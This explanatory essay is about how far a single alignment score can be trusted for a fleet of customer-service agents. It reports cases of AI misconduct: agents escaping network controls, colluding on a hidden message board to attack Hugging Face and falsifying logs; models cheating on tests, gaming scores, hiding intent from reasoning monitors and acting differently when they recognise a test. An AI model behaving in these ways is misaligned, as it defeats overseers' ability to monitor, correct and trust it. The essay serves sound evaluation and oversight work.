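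A score can also miss harm to people outside the conversation. Suppose independent sellers offer goods on the company's website and have to pay for refunds. A seller then bears the cost of a forbidden refund but never talks to the agent, and nobody asks the seller for a rating.

The hardest gap to close concerns intentions the agent has not yet acted on. If no customer has offered a refund agent five stars in exchange for a forbidden refund, the company can't tell from past behaviour whether the agent would accept. Li, Fung and colleagues found that existing tests focus more on outside pressure, such as malicious instructions, than on agents' own tendencies. The company can stage a five-star offer, but the agent may recognise the test and behave better than it would otherwise.

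### The Hugging Face incident

Agents acting together can also do harm that none of them could do alone. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

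For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' records on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board. In about five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks, and the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could pass anyway.

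The investigators concluded that the group reached milestones that no single agent would likely have reached. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board.

The investigators did not test an alignment score, so any account of what one would have shown is an inference. A score could have revealed a good deal about individual agents. Those that took part in the attack used a channel they had no permission to use and recognised that the attack was outside their task. A judge model that read one of their records should have flagged it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe.

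Scoring each agent separately would probably not have revealed that the agents were working together. Without a record of who wrote to whom, 700 low scores could have looked like 700 separate faults or one bad model update. If the score included task success, an agent that sacrificed its own task for the group would have looked merely incompetent. Comparing agents with their neighbours could have been misleading, because more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, and the few that stayed out would have looked unusual. An average over all agents would have moved little, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and at most 3.5% of them took part.

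The records were not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Because the score depends on these records, the company should store its logs where agents can't change them.

A count of messages between agents would have been more informative than any of these scores, because the agents should not have sent each other any. The refund company's agents work alone, so the company could count how often one agent reads a note that another has left in a shared customer file, and investigate any sudden rise.

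Better measurement might not have prevented the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind it emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

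### Is alignment one thing?

A single score can provide some evidence about behaviour it does not measure if different kinds of good behaviour tend to occur in the same agents. For example, if honest agents are usually also careful with bank details, an honesty score is also evidence of how careful an agent is with them.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattery, deception and resistance to shutdown. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54, and one common factor accounted for 60% of the variation. They compare this factor to the general factor that psychologists find in intelligence tests.

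The main exception was self-preservation, which had a slightly negative relationship with the common factor (−0.11). Petrova and Burden suggest a tension between self-preservation and general alignment, but with 24 models, a value so close to zero is better read as no relationship. So even in the study that best supports using a single score, the total is almost no guide to whether a model resists being shut down.

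Part of the common factor may be general capability. Its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall model capability, was 0.72, so capability could account for about half of the variation in the factor. *Safetywashing* (2024) had already shown that many safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used benchmarks from that study that did not track capability, and found that most of them hardly correlated with one another. The exception was a group of three tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

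Other studies contradict the idea of a single factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to answer fewer harmless ones (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). So if the refund company averages forbidden refunds and refused valid claims into one score, an agent can become much stricter while its score stays the same.

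Tests designed for agents agree even less. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the same 18 models, released in 2024 and 2025, and found a median correlation of 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B came first on a test of harmful tasks, perhaps partly because it is too small to complete them. On a test of judging agents' records, it recognised only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless, the worst result of any model. Li, Fung and colleagues compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found a concordance of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between the rankings) to 1 (perfect agreement). For comparison, Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between capability benchmarks.

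Capability doesn't correlate with all safety measures in the same direction either. In Wang and colleagues' study, models with more factual knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour). Averages can also hide large differences within one area of safety. In *ActBench* (2026), which covers 15 kinds of risky agent behaviour, models' safety scores for leaking data ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 out of 1, and no model reached 0.5 on deceptive use of tools.

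Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on dozens of benchmarks. Whether two benchmarks both used a judge model was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked the models than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Petrova and Burden used one judge model for all 37 behaviours, so some of their common factor may reflect what that judge tends to score highly. In a check of 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated well with people's (0.84), but it rarely chose the same failure criteria as they did.

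Testing too few models can also give a misleading correlation between benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, two of their benchmarks appeared to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

These correlations help estimate how well a score predicts a quality it leaves out. Suppose a score averages 12 measurements, and every pair of qualities, including the missing one, has the same correlation. The score would account for about 50% of the variation in the missing quality at Petrova and Burden's average correlation of 0.54, and about 17% at Wang and colleagues' 0.22. In both cases, many agents with high scores could still do badly on the missing quality.

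All of these studies compare different models, whereas the refund company runs copies of one model. Honesty and caution may be correlated across models because developers who invest in one also invest in the other. That is no reason to expect the same correlation among copies that differ only in their memories. The refund habit, for example, improves speed and courtesy but reduces compliance. The company should calculate the correlations within its own fleet and recalculate them after each change of model.

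### Comparing the score with incidents

Petrova and Burden propose checking scores against incident reports and user complaints. For every incident, the company can look up the agent's score from the week before. Suppose the company learned of 12 incidents last quarter, and 10 of the agents involved had scored below the fleet's median. If the score had nothing to do with incidents, a result at least this strong would occur only about 2% of the time. If six or seven had scored below the median, there would be no sign that the score gave any warning. The company should leave out incidents that it discovered because of a low score, since they would make the score look better than it is.

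The company should closely investigate each incident that involved a high-scoring agent. METR's questions for such investigations, which The Decoder lists, are a good starting point. They cover the conditions under which the incident happened, which safeguards were active, whether several copies of the model colluded, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The company should also ask which measurement ought to have changed, because if there is none, it has found a dimension that the score does not measure.

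### Auditing agents with high scores

Incidents reveal a gap only after someone has noticed the harm. The company can look for gaps earlier by reviewing randomly chosen agents with scores above 80. If reviewers examine 300 of them and find no serious problem, the company can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of its high-scoring agents have a problem that these reviewers would recognise. The reviews cost $15,000 at $50 each and take 12 weeks at 25 agents a week.

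Such an audit would probably miss the two high-scoring agents with the refund habit from the earlier example. It is better at finding common problems that the score does not measure, such as the invented explanations. Reviewers should read the conversations before they see the measurements, or they may only check what has already been measured.

The company can choose some further agents by looking for odd patterns behind an ordinary total. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the chance that a test-taker passes each item:

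P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. Suppose an agent with an ability of 1 faces an easy case (b = −2) and a hard one (b = 3), both with a = 1.5. It should pass the easy case 99% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time. The chance that it passes only the easy case is 94%, and the chance that it passes only the hard one is about one in 1,900. Both results give the same total, one pass out of two. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable the whole pattern of passes and failures is.

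To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the models did this only for their weakest category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase. The statistic caught at least 80% of these selective cases while flagging 10% of ordinary models. A model that is more cautious on every item may still have a normal pattern, so the company also has to compare the model's results with earlier ones. The models in this test were following an instruction, and a model that adapted to tests on its own might do so less obviously. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the method would flag about 1,000 sound agents in a fleet of 10,000, so it is useful for choosing which agents to audit but not for deciding which to correct.

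### Reviewing without a checklist

A fixed list of measurements can find only the problems its designers thought of. The company should also have a few people read records each week without a checklist and write down anything that would worry the policy's owner. Some of these readers should come from outside the team that runs the agents, and the readers should sometimes talk to sellers and other people whom the agents affect but never interact with.

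These readers will miss harm that develops over weeks or between agents if they see only single conversations, so they should also get everything that happened on one customer's account in a month, or all the notes that a group of agents left for one another. When the same problem turns up repeatedly, the company can add a measurement of it to the score. This is a practical version of the changing objective that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

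### Recording known gaps next to the number

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting a safety score together with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models it covers. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, offer designers of safety tests a checklist for similar purposes. An operator also needs to list what the score leaves out. The refund company's dashboard could show this table below an agent's score of 86:

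| Not in the score | Check in the meantime | Last done |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty of explanations | A person reads 50 rejected claims a month | September |
| Costs to independent sellers | Survey of 200 sellers every quarter | July |
| Leaks of bank details | A program searches all outgoing messages | Today |
| Contact between agents | Daily count of shared notes | Today |
| Willingness to trade refunds for ratings | Staged offers, which agents may recognise | Never |

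Each row needs a named person responsible for the check. The last column matters most to a manager about to give agents more freedom because their scores are high. In this table, nobody has yet tested whether the agents would trade refunds for ratings, so a score of 86 is no reason to raise their refund limit.

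## Keeping the score from being gamed

Suppose the refund company starts using its score for more than raising alarms. It copies the memories of its highest-scoring agents to its lowest-scoring ones, picks prompts by the scores they produce, and pays the operating team a bonus when the fleet average rises. Each of these uses creates pressure to game the score, which means raising it without improving what it is meant to measure. That pressure can come from the agent, from training or selection, or from the people who run the fleet.

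### Where the pressure comes from

An agent may look for a shortcut itself. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an unreleased agent that had to name lakes above a certain size and cite a web page for its answer. It found the lakes but couldn't supply the citation, so it posted its own answer online and cited that. The answer would have passed a check that only required a citation.

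Selecting agents by score can spread behaviour that games the score, even if no agent tries to game it. Suppose the company measures compliance by the raw share of permitted refunds, on which an agent with the refund habit scored 97.5 and a sound one 94.5. Every week it replaces the memories of the lowest-scoring tenth of its 10,000 agents with copies from the highest-scoring tenth. If 100 agents have the habit, they are all among the top 1,000, so about 100 of the copies carry it. The number with the habit doubles to 200 after one week and reaches 1,600 after four. None of these agents has deceived anyone or needs to know that a score exists. Training works in a similar way, because it strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward.

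People whose pay depends on the score can raise it without changing the agents. The operating team could pass difficult claims to human staff to keep them out of the score, or press for a looser threshold. It could also take credit for chance improvements, since most agents that score low one week through bad luck will score higher the next week whatever the team does.

Developers have a similar conflict of interest when they judge their own models. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, disputes this because METR had estimated days earlier that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model of similar capability, so Anthropic may be right, but it had a large stake in the answer.

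### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A common version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, which often occur together.

**Regressional.** A score is partly quality and partly error, so choosing the agents with the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If quality and error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the error averages zero, then:

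expected quality = average + (score − average) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half. In a fleet with an average of 86, the company should then expect an agent picked for its score of 88 to have a true quality of 87.

The more candidates the company compares, the more the winner's score tends to overstate its quality. If the company tries 100 versions of a prompt, and both their quality and the error in their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will typically score about 7 points above the average. About half of that lead will disappear when the company scores the same prompt on new conversations.

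*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat, because a company can use Bayes' rule to shrink each score towards the average. Shrinking matters most when some scores are less certain than others. Suppose quality has an average of 86 and a variance of 4. An agent that scores 92 on a few conversations, with an error variance of 12, has an expected quality of 87.5. An agent that scores 90 on many conversations, with an error variance of 1, has an expected quality of 89.2 and is the better choice. Manheim and Garrabrant still call the regressional form unavoidable, and they are right that shrinking cannot show which of two agents with equally certain scores was lucky.

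**Extremal.** A relationship that holds for ordinary agents may fail for extreme ones. Among agents that take two to twelve minutes per case, the faster ones may well have more satisfied customers. If the company keeps selecting for speed until cases take 20 seconds, the agents may stop opening the photographs that customers send.

Rare, large errors create a related problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimizing a measure too far depends on how often its errors are very large. They call the law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it does harm. For example, if a logging fault gives ten random agents a score of 100, which agents almost never get otherwise, the ten top-scoring agents in the fleet are of average quality. If the fault is more common in agents that retry blocked refunds,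 the company would do better to pick agents at random.

**Causal.** The score and the quality it is meant to measure may rise together without one causing the other. Agents that have the refund policy in their context might both quote it more often and make fewer forbidden refunds. If the company instructs every agent to quote a paragraph of the policy, a score that counts quotations will rise, but the agents that apply the policy badly won't improve.

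In the **adversarial** case, someone with a different goal exploits the score. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Similarly, if the refund company paid its operating team for each forbidden refund the team reversed, the team would have a reason to leave a corrupted memory in place.

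### Training too hard on a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a model is optimised too far against a score. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer and whose scores developers use to train other models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against these imitations and used the gold model to check the results.

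They tried two kinds of pressure. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, the imitation's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. The gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

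reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. The constant α reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and β reflects the rate at which that benefit erodes. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. In the other formula, it falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

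With best-of-n selection, the gold score falls fairly slowly after its peak as n grows. If the score peaked when the program chose the best of 100 answers, the formula implies that the program would have to choose from about 5 million to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so the values of d for the two methods aren't comparable.

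Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalizing movement away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. They also note that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

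*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats accurate scaling laws as a goal, and notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. A company that optimises its score should therefore expect a peak, but it can't calculate in advance where it will be.

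### A result that depends on how cheating counts

By 2026, agents could exploit a test directly. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

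METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The last column of this table applies the same three treatments to an invented refund agent that solves 70 of 100 test cases properly, fails 10, and looks up the expected answer in the other 20.

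| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% interval) | Refund agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 70, alarm |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 87.5 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | 90 |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this method puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest of METR's three figures corresponds to nearly seven working weeks. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success treats an exploit as skill. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

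The refund company has an easier choice, because it wants to measure behaviour rather than ability, and looking up the answer is bad behaviour. It should count cheating as failure and report the number of cases separately. It should set this rule before it sees any results, since otherwise the operating team could choose whichever way of counting avoids an alarm. The score would still depend on detecting the cheating. If the company overlooked half of the 20 cases, the agent would score 80 and not trigger an alarm.

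METR was somewhat reassured by how visible the model's faults were, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. METR could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

### Training against a monitor

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) shows how training could produce such a model. Baker and colleagues trained a coding agent with a reward that fell when a monitor detected signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure of this kind, the agent kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. A penalty on what the agent writes can reduce the cheating or only the writing about it, and the monitor can't distinguish the two.

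The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines keep models' reasoning away from automated graders. The guidelines also advise developers not to reward exploits of the test environment and to penalise models that attempt them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model.

Developers can break such a rule by accident. OpenAI reported that graders that read the reasoning of some recent models had influenced the models' rewards. It presented evidence that the mistake had not made the reasoning less useful to monitors, and Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

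A model's reasoning may become less informative even if graders are kept away from it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in some tests the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates, during training as well as before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour.

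The refund company doesn't train its model, but it can make the same mistake when it selects prompts. If it kept whichever prompt produced the fewest flags on written reasoning, it might end up with the one under which agents wrote the least about their motives. Instead, it should choose prompts by what the agents did with customers' refunds.

### Agents that recognise tests

Standing test tasks are harder to interpret if agents can tell them from real work. Anthropic measures this in audit scenarios by examining the model's internal activations. An investigator reviews each record with tools for reading these activations, and a judge model rates from 1 to 10 how strongly they link awareness of a test to the model's choices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of records rated 6 or higher in the system card for Mythos 5.2:

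| Model | Records in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, or in which direction. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic itself thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. OpenAI reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

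Agents can look better than they are if they recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a refund agent pays a forbidden refund in 6% of the tempting cases it believes are real and in 1% of those it believes are tests. It recognises 60% of the company's staged cases as tests and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests. It therefore pays forbidden refunds in 3% of staged cases and about 5.8% of real ones. If the next model recognises 90% of staged cases and otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate falls to 1.5%, although customers receive just as many forbidden refunds.

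Some measured improvements may come partly from models recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training reduced covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% of tests for the model o3. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected this result.

Models can also behave worse in a test than in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases but only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan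 cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

Models' success depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they noticed they were being tested. When they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models are a small sample.

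A small experiment with an Anthropic model seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour". The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. However, the line also hinted at the objective, and peralice calls the result tentative because it comes from one task and a few days' work.

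The same post shows how a good test score can mislead. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's benchmark, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Some runs that had looked like grader errors turned out to be cases where the model had misdescribed its own solution. But on other tasks, peralice found that Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

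Because the error can go in either direction, the refund company can't correct its test scores by subtracting a fixed amount. It should compare staged cases with similar real ones, such as those of customers whose warranties have actually expired, and record the gap for each version of the model. The tests remain useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

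OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that, when crossed, block further work. Such a threshold can be gamed if the measurement is based only on what models write about being tested.

### Defences and their costs

The best protection is a measurement that nobody uses to train, select or reward anything. For the refund company, this could be a monthly human review of random conversations. If a new prompt raises the score from 86 to 92 but the reviewers find as many forbidden refunds as before, the company should not trust the increase. Gao and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with their gold model.

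When violations are rare, people must read many conversations to detect a change in their rate. If the rate of forbidden refunds doubled from 0.64% to 1.28% of conversations, readers would find about 6 in 1,000 conversations before the increase and 13 in 1,000 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 5,000 conversations, they would find about 32 before and 64 after, which is hard to explain by chance, but reading 5,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 167 hours. The company must also avoid using the results to choose between prompts, because it would then need another measurement to check whether the improvement was real.

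Test tasks become less reliable over time and need replacing. OpenAI has found that newer models can spot artificial details, such as inconsistent replies from simulated tools, in environments that seemed realistic to older models. Real use also reveals problems that no test covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when staff used a model built for long tasks, and that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

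Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of a similar practice, retraining the reward model as optimisation proceeds. Under simplifying assumptions, using k successive versions adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one version to four adds about 1.4βd, and going from four to eight adds about 0.7βd. The formula implies that the first few replacements help most, but it does not apply directly to test cases. New tests make scores harder to compare over time.

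Auditing agents, which are AI models that search for failures in other models, can supplement fixed tests. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Such a search needs a lot of computing power, and it produces examples of misbehaviour rather than a rate because the auditors look for situations in which models fail.

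Outside evaluators have less reason to want a good score, but their independence depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions because of this approval process, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

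OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence. As thezvi points out, this arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

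Keeping a test secret makes it harder to game, but it also makes the score harder to challenge. If the refund company published its staged cases, the operating team could write prompts that handled exactly those. If it kept everything secret, a seller who paid for forbidden refunds couldn't find out whether the score measured such refunds. The company can publish what it measures, the weights, the thresholds, the judge's known error rates and how it treats cheating, while keeping secret the individual cases and which conversations it samples. An outside auditor should see everything, including the secret material.

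The people who run the agents should not control the agents' score. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. This separates the decision from the team that built the model, but not from the organisation that benefits from releasing it. The refund company should have someone outside the operating team choose the samples, the judge model and the rule for missing data, and should not tie that person's pay to the score. This will slow some decisions, and an outsider may misread a case that the team understands.

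The team should therefore be able to contest a score by pointing to particular conversations it believes the judge misread, but not to ask for a new sample because the result was disappointing. An agent with a 20% chance of passing any one sample by luck has a 59% chance of passing at least one of four independent samples.

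## Choosing what happens when the threshold is crossed

When an agent's score falls below the threshold, the refund company can do anything from reading more of the agent's conversations to shutting it down. The table lists eight responses, roughly in order of severity. The times are estimates for a company that has already prepared the response.

| Response | Time to take effect | Can the company undo it? | Cause it addresses | Harm if it is the wrong response |
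|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer sampling | Minutes | Yes | None, but it gathers evidence | A drifted agent keeps paying forbidden refunds |
| Human review | Hours to days | Yes | None, but it can find the cause | Staff lose time, and a drifted agent works on in the meantime |
| Narrower permissions | Minutes | Yes, though customers will have waited | Any cause that does harm through that permission | A sound agent's customers wait for money they are owed |
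| Clearing memory | Minutes | Only from a backup | Misleading memories | The agent forgets open cases, and evidence may disappear |
| Returning to an earlier version | Minutes to hours | Yes | A faulty change to the model, instructions or tools | Old faults and outdated rules come back |
| Steering the model's internal state | Weeks to develop, then immediate | Yes | A tendency that has a known internal direction | Other behaviour changes too |
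| Retraining | Weeks | Only by restoring the old weights | Behaviour learned in the weights | Every agent may acquire a new fault |
| Stopping | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but half-finished tasks may need repair | Any cause | Staff have to take over all of the agent's work |

Closer sampling, human review, narrower permissions and stopping are useful before anyone knows why the score fell. Each of the other four repairs a particular cause, so it can leave the problem in place or add a new one if the company has guessed the cause wrong. The company should usually restrict the agent first, then find the cause before attempting a repair.

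Narrowing an agent's permissions is often a better first step than stopping it. If one conversation in five involves a refund, staff can approve those refunds while the agent handles everything else. Under the cost rule and prices given earlier, this is worth doing once the probability of drift exceeds about 13%, compared with 63% for stopping the agent completely. Stopping makes sense when the agent could also do harm in other ways, such as by leaking bank details.

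### Finding the cause before repairing it

To find the cause, the company can copy the flagged agent, change one part at a time and replay the same cases with simulated payments. Suppose it uses 50 cases in which a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids:

| Copy of the agent | Forbidden refunds if a memory is the cause | Forbidden refunds if a model update is the cause |
|---|---|---|
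| Unchanged | 30 | 30 |
| With an empty memory | 2 | 29 |
| With last month's model | 29 | 2 |
| With last month's payment tool | 31 | 30 |

Clearing an agent's memory doesn't fix a bad model update, because the agent restarts with the same faulty model, and going back to last month's model doesn't help an agent that still remembers being praised for refunds. Sometimes either change alone will stop the refunds. For example, a new model might follow stored examples more literally than the old one did, so the memory causes harm only when combined with the update. The company can then remove the memory immediately, but other agents may hold similar memories that the new model will also follow.

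There is good evidence for clearing an agent's memory when the memory is causing the harmful choices. In Shao and colleagues' test with hand-written memories, those choices occurred only when the memories were present. But the company should copy the memory before it deletes anything, to keep the evidence and to recover details such as a replacement that the agent promised a customer. If reviewers can identify the entries that link refunds to ratings, deleting only those does less damage than clearing the whole memory.

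Returning to an earlier version can also bring back outdated instructions. The September version of the agent's instructions contains the 30-day return period, so restoring it in October would make the agent refuse valid claims. The company should restore only the part that caused the problem. If it rents its model, it also depends on the supplier to keep the old version of the model available.

### Three corrections tested in simulation

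Figures for how well corrections work are rare, and the most precise ones come from a simulation. Rath compared three corrections on the Agent Stability Index, using 50 simulated workflows for each and following them for 200 interactions:

- Memory consolidation summarises the last 100 interactions every 50 turns and discards what the agent no longer needs.
- Drift-aware routing gives work to the more stable agents and resets drifting ones to their original prompts with an empty context.
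- Behavioural anchoring adds examples of the agent's early work to its prompt, and adds more of them as drift increases.

| Correction | Index at the start | Index after 200 interactions | Reported drift reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.67 | |
| Memory consolidation | 0.93 | 0.81 | 51.9% |
| Drift-aware routing | 0.94 | 0.84 | 63.0% |
| Behavioural anchoring | 0.93 | 0.86 | 70.4% |
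| All three | 0.94 | 0.89 | 81.5% |

The last column shows what percentage of the index's decline each correction prevented. Without correction, the index fell by 0.27. With memory consolidation, it ended 0.14 higher than it did without correction, so 51.9% of the decline was prevented (0.14 / 0.27). The percentages therefore describe the index, not the number of mistakes, although the paper's conclusion presents its results as an "error reduction" of 67% to 81%.

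A company should not expect the same percentages from real agents. The simulation modelled the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude models, so the benefit of each correction depends on the causes of drift built into the simulation. If a cluttered history causes much of the simulated drift, trimming the history will prevent much of it. A real agent with one harmful memory might keep that memory in every summary because it looks like a useful lesson about ratings.

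Behavioural anchoring also has an advantage on the index because it puts examples from the index's own baseline period into the prompt. An agent that paid forbidden refunds from its first day would be given those refunds as examples, and its score would rise.

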